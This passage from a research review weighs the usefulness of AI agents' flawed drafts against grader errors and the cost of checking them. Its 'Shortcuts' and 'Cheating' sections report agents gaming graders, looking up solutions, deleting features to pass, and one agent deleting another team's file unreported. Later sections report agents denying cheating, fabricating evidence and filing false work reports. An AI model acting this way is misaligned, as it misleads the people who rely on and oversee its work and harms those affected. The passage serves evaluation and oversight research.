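| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

The two stronger models fixed nearly everything when they were told what was wrong. They did much worse when they had to find the rules themselves, and the largest model was no better at this than the medium one. So many of the faults that maintainers reject may be easy for an agent to fix once someone has identified them.

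General comments were much less useful. Wynter gave two of the models comments from GitHub Copilot's automatic code review, which had no custom rules for these projects. Before the check that the code compiled, Sonnet 5.5 repaired 47% of changes alone and 46% with Copilot's comments. Haiku 4.5 improved from 28% to 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking an agent to find and fix any problems can also create work. On five changes without defects, Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs.

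Incomplete feedback can make an agent perform worse. In one test, a change had broken four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call in four of five runs, although it had fixed all four every time it worked without the checker.

If a maintainer or researcher supplies the feedback, the time they spend on it is part of repair time. Telling an agent "this file may not import that one" takes seconds, but finding the violation may take half an hour. The review time in METR's studies therefore remains even if agents carry out every correction perfectly.

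Wynter's results are probably a best case for feedback. The author works for the company that makes the checker, and the checker already had rules against the kinds of defect that the researchers planted. The agents that received findings also had different instructions, and they got a second session if problems remained. The planted defects may also be easier to describe than the faults in an agent's own drafts.

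The closest evidence on newer models working without feedback comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A draft with any of these faults scores zero. Other drafts receive a score that also depends on matters such as style and readability.

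In one task, the agent has to add a function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the correct message, so a test of the output would pass. But if a maintainer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there. The project's maintainer treats this as a reason not to merge the code.

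Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The share of mergeable drafts is at least as high as each score, because a draft that misses any requirement gets zero and one that meets them all can still lose points for style. At least half of Opus 4.8's drafts on the full set therefore met the maintainers' requirements at the first attempt.

Scores on the hardest tasks have since risen quickly. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cognition, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on them, compared with about 10% for the previous Opus model. Cognition's staff first suspected a bug in the benchmark, but the model's performance in their own work was consistent with the score.

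Newer models clearly write mergeable code more often, but it's hard to say whether a draft that passes the tests is now more likely to be mergeable. FrontierCode's tasks are harder than those METR used, and its scores don't measure how many rejected drafts would have passed ordinary tests. To find out, maintainers would have to review a new set of passing drafts from current models.

### Shortcuts to a correct answer

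In Wynter's study, the quickest way to remove a defect was often to delete the feature that contained it. Working alone, Claude Fable 5.1 did this in 44 of 125 runs. A grader that checked only whether the defect was gone would have given the model 80%, but the model fixed the defect and kept the feature in only 45% of runs. The same grader would have ranked Fable 5.1 above Sonnet 5.5, which repaired slightly more of the changes.

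The checker normally warned agents when they had removed a file that belonged to the change. Fable 5.1 never deleted features with this warning on, but it did so in 17 of 125 runs with the warning off, even though it still had the other findings. This suggests that the model could keep the feature but did not treat that as part of the task until the feedback made it explicit.

Research tasks have shortcuts too. In the earlier version of CORE-Bench, 20 of the 45 tasks had them. In one task that Nadgir and colleagues describe, the agent had to find how many arguments about methods a study's defenders had made after a replication contradicted it. The paper's data included a column that marked these arguments, so an agent could get the answer by counting the rows marked "TRUE".

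The benchmark's designers had not noticed most of these flaws because earlier agents rarely got far enough to exploit them. Those agents often failed at the start, when the software libraries they installed conflicted. Nadgir and colleagues later found the shortcuts by using AI models to flag suspicious steps in the logs of stronger agents, then checking the logs by hand. The share of false passes on a benchmark can therefore grow as agents improve, even if the tasks stay the same.

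An agent that could have used a shortcut may not have done so. After Nadgir and colleagues removed or edited the flawed tasks and added ten new ones, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. The top agents evidently didn't need the shortcuts to score well, although some of their earlier passes on the flawed tasks may have been little evidence of reproduction.

A grader that compares only the final number can't distinguish a reproduced result from a copied one. On one task, an agent running GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of a broken link. It searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the link, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. The grader correctly failed it. If the agent had copied the number from the right experiment, it would have passed without running any of the paper's code.

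Whether an indirect route is acceptable depends on what the researcher wants to know. In 59 runs, agents abandoned the paper's code and wrote their own version, and about two thirds of those runs passed. Such a draft could be very useful for confirming the published number, since an independent calculation has produced it. But a researcher who plans to build on the paper's code would still not know whether that code works.

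### Cheating

Some agents pass by doing things their users would not allow, such as tampering with the grader or looking up the solution. In METR's study of 18 issues, the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub several times, and METR excluded those runs. According to *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI's page tracking scores on that version of the benchmark, a run now scores zero if the agent used the internet unfairly, for instance by consulting a source that contained the solution.

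Current models cheat at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

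Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent would have passed a test that measured only free space.

These rates are the share of all runs that involve cheating, but a researcher looking at a passing draft needs to know the share of passes that do, which can be much higher. Suppose an agent cheats in 8% of its runs and passes every time it cheats. If it passes 80% of all its runs, one pass in ten involves cheating, but if the tasks are harder and it passes only 16%, half of its passes do. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that 37.1% of passes on a set of cybersecurity tasks involved cheating.

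The instructions probably matter as well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work that passed a set of visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work, 33% cheated. METR's agent could not see its tests, so it could not tailor its code to them. Researchers who give an agent both a task and its tests are closer to Vaid's set-up and can expect more false passes than METR's figures imply.

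One accepted cheat can also lead to others. When agents in Vaid's experiments saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. If a research group's agents share a folder of earlier work, one false pass could therefore lead to many more.

Researchers also cannot rely on asking the agent how it got its result. In experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models that had attempted to cheat did not consistently admit it when asked, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some said that the task allowed it, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

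## Failed attempts that still save work

Graders also make the opposite mistake and reject acceptable drafts. Once evaluators remove these false fails, the remaining failed drafts are unfinished or wrong, and the time they save depends on what a person can use from them.

### Correct drafts that graders reject

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 tasks in the benchmark that METR had used for its study of maintainers. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

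In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. In one task, the agent has to make a diagram-drawing tool use type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what its code does.

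In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not mention. For example, one task describes a single bug in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The developers' original change fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three, so agents often fixed the described bug correctly and still failed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that this kind of mismatch can arise even when the description and the tests each look reasonable.

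OpenAI counted faulty tasks, not correct drafts that failed. METR looked at failing drafts for 27 issues in the same benchmark and found a valid fix among them for only one issue. Both results can be true, because OpenAI picked the tasks where faulty tests were most likely, and an agent can fail a faulty task through its own errors.

An agent that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so these tasks could account for most of the remaining failures. But some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning showed that it remembered a required parameter from the project's release notes. On such a task, a model can solve the problem as described and still fail because it doesn't remember the project.

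OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose description specified a single space but whose hidden test required two.

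A broken task can also produce false passes. The engineers found that in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The top pass rate had reached 80.3%, although by these counts only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound. The top model must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% of the benchmark.

Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudge drafts. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks, then had an AI model judge whether each draft solved the problem. By the AI model's judgments, the tests rejected 24% of correct drafts and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result, and its AI judge may have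 made mistakes.

With error rates like these, false fails become a larger share of all failures as agents improve. If a share p of an agent's drafts is correct, the grader fails 24% of those and 91.5% of the rest, so the share of failures that are false is:

0.24p / (0.24p + 0.915(1 − p))

This is 21% for an agent that is right half the time and 51% for one that is right 80% of the time. A researcher who throws away every failed draft from the better agent would lose correct work about half the time.

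Other graders have lower false-fail rates. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent has to repair the code. Two of the paper's authors checked 50 drafts that had failed only the hidden test. They judged 45 to be real failures, three to be false fails and two to be ambiguous, a false-fail rate of 6% (95% interval 2.1% to 16.2%). In two of the three false fails, the agent had correctly rejected an invalid token but reported a different error from the one the test required.

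Stricter tests can add to the problem by rejecting correct work. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) compares how well 12 coding agents write tests that separate correct code changes from incorrect ones. The agent that scored highest at catching incorrect changes, at 88.57%, wrote tests that accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. An evaluator who tightens a grader to stop false passes therefore also needs to check that it accepts correct drafts.

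In CORE-Bench, false fails came mostly from how the grader compared answers. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks in the earlier version, CORE-Bench Hard:

| Error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key has the lowest |
| Unclear or mistaken question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset without making clear which one |
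| Grading or rounding | 7 | The agent reports a full value from a text file, but the key has the rounded value from a figure |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The data was at a web address that no longer works |

A fail on an unsolvable task is correct, since the person who wanted the result still doesn't have it. But it isn't evidence of a weak agent, and Nadgir and colleagues removed such tasks. In the corrected benchmark, rounding, precision or answer format caused only three of the 56 failures.

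### What a real failure leaves behind

Real failures differ in how much a person can keep and in what kind of work remains:

| What is left | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|
| A nearly finished product | Correct or add the missing parts, then check the whole |
| A working environment or pipeline | Finish the run, or write a new analysis that uses the same setup |
| A diagnosis | Confirm the cause, apply the fix and rerun |
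| An idea | Work out the details, which may be most of the job |
| A negative result | Check that the experiment could have detected an effect, and rerun it if not |

Nearly finished products often fail because of formatting errors, which were the main reason GPT-5 lost comparisons in GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues found stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs and glaring formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files. General instructions to inspect the pages before submitting eliminated the black squares and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors to 64%. Code tends to need more repair. METR estimated that fixing drafts that failed their tests would take about 48 minutes, compared with 78 minutes for doing the task unaided.

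An agent that never reaches an answer can still leave behind a working environment. On a CORE-Bench task about the sharing of political news, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 compiled a difficult statistics library, then ran out of time while processing a large dataset. A researcher could keep the environment and let the program finish, which takes mostly computer time. This kind of setup can also be hard for people. In the small trial by Nadgir and colleagues, agents working alone fully or partly overcame 112 of the 114 obstacles they met, while people without an agent left 11 of 60 unresolved.

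Finding the cause of a failure may take hours, even if fixing it takes seconds. When a long file path crashed several CORE-Bench runs, for instance, changing one setting fixed the problem. If an agent finds the cause and then times out, the next person can make the fix and rerun the program. They need to confirm the diagnosis, because a wrong one would send them looking in the wrong place.

The idea in a failed draft is the part whose value is hardest to predict. The flawed proof that Marc Lackenby read contained a strategy he knew how to complete, but another reader might have seen only the gap. How much work it takes to repair such a draft depends heavily on who receives it.

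### How bad GPT-5's losing drafts were

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a set of GPT-5's losing drafts by severity:

| Rating | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | About 3% |
| Bad | Unfit for use, such as an incoherent or irrelevant answer | About 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the professional's version was stronger | About 48% |
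| Model better | The second expert preferred GPT-5's draft | 23% |

The paper reports about 29% for the first two ratings together, and the 26% and 48% follow by subtraction.

GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its drafts were bad or catastrophic. If an expert could use all the others unchanged, the acceptance rate would be 82% instead of 39%. The average time with one attempt would then be 113.5 + 0.18 × 404, or 186 minutes. That is a speedup of 2.2, compared with 1.12 if every losing draft had to be redone from scratch.

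This estimate is probably too favourable to the model. A draft that an expert calls usable may still need an hour's work before it goes to a client, and nobody measured this extra work. The estimate also leaves out any harm from the catastrophic drafts, which were nearly 2% of the total.

The 23% also doesn't mean that GPT-5 deserved a much higher win rate. Expert graders agree with one another only 71% of the time, so a second opinion would reverse many of GPT-5's wins as well as its losses. The second experts rated only the drafts that had lost.

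### How often developers used imperfect drafts

In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied how people used AI drafts while developing an AI model for research and engineering. They collected 769 task records from 56 people who wrote software, ran training and evaluated results for the project. Almost all the tasks involved AI.

In the 627 tasks with a record of what happened to the main AI output, people used 95.9% of these outputs in the finished work in some form, took only ideas from 3.2% and did not adopt 1.0%. But 56.5% needed substantive revision. A grader that passed only outputs needing no such revision would have passed at most 43.5%, less than half the share that people used.

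The AI made most of the revisions, usually with human guidance. Of the 354 outputs that needed substantive changes, the AI revised 75.4% after a person gave feedback, and a person edited 19.2% directly. Participants' accounts of the worst difficulty in each task show a similar pattern. People helped resolve 76.0% of these difficulties, mostly by adding context or clarifying requirements (35.2%) or by diagnosing the problem or changing the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work in 3.2% of cases and took over in 0.7%.

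Repair time on this project therefore probably went mainly to working out what was wrong and explaining it. This fits Wynter's finding that agents fix most planted defects once someone identifies them. Guo and colleagues did not record how many hours the feedback took, so producing a revised output may have saved a week or taken longer than doing the task by hand.

The records come from a single project, and the participants were AI developers describing their own work from memory. There was no comparison group working without AI. "Some form" could mean a whole program or a few lines of one. If the main output of a task was the last of several drafts, the records would not include earlier ones that people threw away. The 1.0% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a researcher in another field would discard a draft.

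Participants also said that 33.2% of 455 completed tasks would have been infeasible for them without AI, though nobody tested this. If they are right, those tasks have no unaided time to compare with, so a repair share cannot measure what the drafts were worth.

### A flawed document that needed a day of review

*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) compared how much human time went into an agent's document and an expert's. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. When it displays a formula, it leaves out many of the labels that give the type of object each symbol stands for. If it leaves out too many, it may reconstruct a different formula when it reads the text back in. Isabelle already had an algorithm for choosing which labels to keep, but no one had proved that it kept enough and no more than necessary.

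One expert wrote definitions and proofs by hand, while an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 worked independently, using the same published papers and code. The agent's first draft had workable strategies for both proofs. But the proofs covered only a special case, important definitions were missing, and the claim that the algorithm kept no unnecessary labels had a loophole that made it trivially true.

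Three times, a human reviewer listed the document's faults and the agent revised it. The agent had also reviewed its own work and soon judged it publishable, but it had missed significant faults that the human found. After four rounds, the team still did not consider the document fit to publish, but they considered it ready for formalization, in which someone translates a proof into Isabelle's language so that the program can check it.

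The agent's document cost $70 and took two hours of computing and one day of human review, while the expert's version took about five days of work. If both documents had met the same standard, review and repair would have taken 20% of the time needed to write the document unaided. But the expert's version was clearer and more elegant, so someone who needed a publishable text would save less than four days.

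Some of the repair also happened in the next stage, when a second agent formalized both documents. The computing costs were almost identical, at $140 for the agent's document and $139 for the expert's, but the agent's document needed more rounds of human review. Isabelle checked the proofs, so the reviewers could concentrate on whether the formal statements matched the written ones. One mismatch remained at the end, although the reviewers had pointed it out repeatedly.

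The expert had assumed that the claim about unnecessary labels was trivial, and realized it needed to be stated and proved only after learning of the agent's work. This makes the comparison less clean, since the human document benefited from the AI one. It also means the draft would have been useful to the expert even if no one had repaired it.

### Good engineering for weak research

Repair would have been much harder for the two agent-written machine learning papers that reviewers rejected. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two conference submissions that were not yet public. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

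The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts with code to reproduce every result. People stepped in to work around a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable text. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

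The agents then gave up on those hypotheses too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours after small experiments, and spent much of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. A researcher would have to retest the approaches on larger and more realistic data to establish a sound negative result. The agent's code might make this faster, but most of the scientific work would remain.

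Feedback did not fix these papers as it had the Isabelle document. An AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Both machine learning agents needed to change their approach, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. The Isabelle agent's approach was already sound, and it could fill the gaps that a reviewer listed. The machine learning runs also had no human reviewer to say which objections mattered most.

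The failed attempts did produce a few minor results of interest. Training a model on harmful answers to narrow questions can make it misbehave more generally, and one agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. A researcher might follow that up even though the agent's paper failed as a whole.

The study can't establish how often agents fail in this way, because it covered only two research questions and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own favoured approaches. Some of its lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, had similar problems. The team plans to test newer models. It did not measure whether the agents' code and literature reviews would have helped the authors finish sooner.

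### When a failed draft is worth nothing or less

If the approach is wrong throughout, good work on the details may not be worth keeping. On one CORE-Bench task described by Nadgir and colleagues, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 could not install a library that the paper's code depended on. It wrote its own version of the analysis, prepared the data differently and got the wrong value. A researcher who wants to reproduce the paper has to go back to the original code, and the agent's version is little help with that.

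Even a small error can take a long time to repair if the draft is hard to understand. Suppose an agent writes a 2,000-line analysis script with one mistake that would take ten minutes to correct. If the researcher needs five hours to understand the script but could write a simpler one in four, starting again is quicker. The time spent understanding a draft is part of the repair, so the number of errors can be a poor guide to the repair share.

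The rejected machine learning papers had this problem. David Africa, one of the reviewers, found the writing so hedged that it often obscured "what was actually done and found", even after the team had asked for a clearer version. The code sprawled across folders without clear, reusable parts. A researcher could ask the agent to explain or simplify such a draft, but would then have to check the explanation too.

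A failed draft can also do harm if someone believes it. A researcher who accepts a badly supported conclusion that no approach could work might abandon a good idea, which would be a much greater loss than the time spent reading the paper. Such a conclusion is riskier than a program that crashes, because the crash is obvious.

Stopping a failing attempt early limits the time lost. In one session of the CORE-Bench trial, an agent spent a long time on the wrong approach before stopping to consult the person, as its instructions required. It then suggested another approach, which worked. The team behind the machine learning papers also screened drafts before asking experts to review them. In pilot runs on the same two questions, agents using less reasoning skimmed the literature and wrote inscrutable papers, which the team did not send to the original authors.

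## Checking a draft and the errors that get through

A flawed draft saves time only if the person who receives it finds the flaw. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written page of figures from three companies' filings. Writing the page by hand would take 90 minutes. One analyst compares it with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the look of the page and passes it on after six minutes without checking it. The second analyst spends 28 fewer minutes, but sends two wrong figures to someone who may act on them.

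An escaped defect is an error that review misses and that stays in the finished work. The GDPval formula assumes no escaped defects and a fixed review time. In Lijo's model of checking, the person chooses how long to check and accepts some risk of missing an error.

### How long to check

A draft contains an error with probability q, and the researcher checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, the chance of finding it in that time is:

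1 − exp(−V/k)

Here k is the average time needed to find an error. If k is 5 minutes, a checker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. In each further five minutes the checker finds 63% of the remaining errors, so the gains shrink.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the researcher finds it and costs 600 minutes later if nobody does. Finding one therefore saves 590 minutes. At the start of the check, each minute has a chance of about q/k of finding an error, so checking pays only if (q/k) × 590 is more than one minute:

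q > k/(600 − 10) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%

If fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, the researcher should use them unchecked. If more do, the best plan is to check for k × ln(q/0.85%) minutes, which brings the share of drafts with an escaped defect down to 0.85%:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
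| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |

The last column barely changes. A better agent makes the researcher faster, but the finished work contains about as many errors until the agent is good enough to use unchecked. Making errors easier to find improves both speed and quality. If an agent linked every number to the log line that produced it, and this cut k from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time for drafts with a 10% error rate would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and half as many errors would remain.

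The value of k depends on the reader as well as the draft, so the same draft can help one researcher and harm another. Suppose 30% of an agent's drafts contain an error, and two researchers would each need 45 minutes to do the task correctly by hand. A specialist finds an error in 5 minutes on average and a newcomer in 20. Including checking, repairs and time lost later to missed errors, each draft takes the specialist about 26 minutes and the newcomer about 67. Using the drafts therefore saves the specialist 19 minutes per task but adds 22 for the newcomer, even though both check for as long as they should.

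People also misjudge how reliable an agent is. If a researcher believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are, and the true rate is above 8.5%, they spend about 12 minutes less on each task, but the extra escaped defects turn this saving into a loss of 33.5 minutes. Believing that errors are ten times more common than they are adds only about 7 minutes of unnecessary checking, so it is safer to trust an agent too little than too much.

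A researcher has to check many drafts to show that an agent is good enough to use unchecked. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.85%, the researcher would have to audit 352 drafts from the same kind of task and find no errors.

Several of these results depend on the assumed curve. When Lijo tried two other curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped defects was no longer constant. That share also varies if the researcher stops at the first error found, from 0.84% when 2% of drafts have an error to 0.60% when 30% do. The 0.85% threshold also comes from the assumed curve. The direction of the over-trust result does not depend on the curve, because someone who underestimates the error rate never spends more time checking than they should, and so lets through at least as many errors as they would with a correct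 estimate.

The model also allows only one error per draft and no false alarms. Real drafts often have several faults, as the code in METR's first study did, and a reviewer can mistake correct work for an error and waste time changing it.

### The price of an escaped defect

To compare time saved with errors let through, someone has to audit the finished work of people with and without AI, without knowing which is which. Lijo then defines three quantities:

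- Time saved is the share of total working time that AI removes.
- Excess escaped defects are the share of finished pieces with an error when people use AI, minus the share when they don't.
- The break-even defect cost is the minutes saved per task divided by the excess escaped defects per task.

Suppose using AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. It then saves time overall only if an escaped defect takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, or 10 hours, to fix. If each defect takes four hours, the extra defects add 7.2 minutes per task and AI still saves 10.8. If each takes 20 hours, they add 36 minutes per task and AI wastes 18. A wrong label on a plot for a group meeting probably takes well under 10 hours to fix, but a wrong number in a published paper could take far longer.

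The same calculation applies in the reverse case, where AI slows people down but catches some of their mistakes. AI is then worth using only when the loss from a defect exceeds the break-even figure.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half did product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, and those who had the model worked faster and produced better answers. The other 373 did a task designed to mislead GPT-4. They used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

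| | Correct recommendations | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

Both groups with GPT-4 were faster but more often wrong. Lijo calculates a break-even point of about 48 minutes per wrong answer from these figures, so AI was worth using on this task only if a bad recommendation to a chief executive could be undone in less time than that.

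Wrong answers from consultants with GPT-4 also read better, so the next reader has less reason to suspect them. Graders who did not know the correct recommendation scored each answer from 1 to 10 for coherence and persuasiveness. Among consultants who got the answer wrong, those with GPT-4 scored about one and a half points higher than those without.

The study is still useful evidence of what people do when an AI's answer looks right but is wrong, even though GPT-4 is long out of date and a current model might well solve this case. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, its lead researcher, told MIT Sloan that participants would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) also attributes the mistakes to over-reliance. Lijo points out that participants lose little by making a mistake in an experiment,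 so even a consultant who knew exactly how unreliable GPT-4 was might not have bothered to check. The published data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Giving a reviewer the wrong error rate

Researchers can isolate over-trust by controlling what a reviewer believes about the drafts. Lijo did this with an AI model as the reviewer and no human participants.

The drafts were briefs like the one the two analysts received, with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. Some contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a tool that displayed one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check everything. Its instructions gave 3 minutes as the time for a lookup and 10 hours as the time lost to an error that got through. A full check therefore took 27 minutes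 and was worth doing if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts had an error.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of which contained an error. When the instructions stated the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through. When they stated 3%, the reviewer made no lookups on 29 of the 40 drafts, and a wrong figure got through in nine briefs (22.5%). Using the stated time values, understating the error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking but added 135 minutes in escaped errors per draft.

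The reviewer still corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so every escaped error came from a line it had not looked up. Skipping the check was the right decision given a 3% error rate and those costs, so the harm came from the false rate. Adding to the instructions that claims about the drafter's record were unverified did little to help. The reviewer often repeated this caveat and then checked nothing, and errors escaped in 17.5% of briefs. A researcher who takes an agent's pass rate on an easy benchmark as a guide to harder work could make the same mistake.

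The experiment supports only part of the checking model. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, so the gains from checking shrank, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts a gradual increase in lookups, and when the reviewer could choose how many to make, it almost always made either none or all nine.

The results come from one AI model on one kind of task, with planted errors and with the costs written into its instructions. They don't directly measure how people check drafts. The review would also have wasted money on the drafter's real output, because Claude Haiku 5.5 made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

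### Whether agents flag their own failures

Researchers could skip much of this checking if agents reliably marked their own failed drafts. Nadgir and colleagues tested this by running five agents on CORE-Bench five more times each and asking for a confidence estimate at the end of every run. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32.1%. No agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than random guessing. Agents were less confident after runs in which more of their commands failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

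On harder tasks, agents are too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, took 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and had a second agent, running the same model, inspect each finished draft and estimate the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual pass rate | Chance of rating a pass above a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
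| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column shows the chance that a randomly chosen passing draft gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing would give 50%. Correcting for the grading errors that Datacurve estimated in SWE-Bench Pro would raise GPT-5.2 Codex's success rate only to about 39%, far below 73%.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate brought the estimates closer to the true rates. For Claude, it also raised the figure in the last column from 55% to 64%, although with 100 tasks that could be chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad drafts by about the same amount, so it doesn't help a researcher decide which drafts to check.

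A model's internal activity may predict its success better than its stated confidence does. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted the success of small open models more accurately from their internal states than from measures based on their output. Users of commercial agents usually cannot access those states.

Most researchers will rely on the agent's own account of its work, which is often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Such claims often accompany real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. After a developer challenged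 a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the time the developer spent reading and thinking.

Some agents go further and invent evidence. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks by agents running seven models, mostly from 2025. In 26% of them, the agent reported a result or a finished task and backed the claim with false evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the attempt could no longer recover. Only 18% of the failed attempts stopped soon after that point.

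The fabrication in these drafts differs from cheating to pass a test, because the drafts failed. The grader caught them, but a researcher without a grader would have had only the agent's claim and the evidence the agent gave for it.

Even when an agent fabricates nothing, an error can stay hidden for many steps. In the median failed attempt that Zhao and colleagues examined, the decisive mistake came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared about ten steps later. In one attempt, a command to change folders failed silently at step 2. The agent built an entire website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23. An AI monitor that read the attempts as they unfolded recognised at most 29% of those already beyond recovery.

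Comparing a finished report with the log works better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report, the log and a list of common ways such reports go wrong. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims and was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. The same model found only 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. A tool like this would reduce k in the checking model, since the researcher would know where to look. But it can only detect a mismatch between the report and the log, so it would miss an unsound method that the agent described accurately.

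### Equal pass rates, different failures

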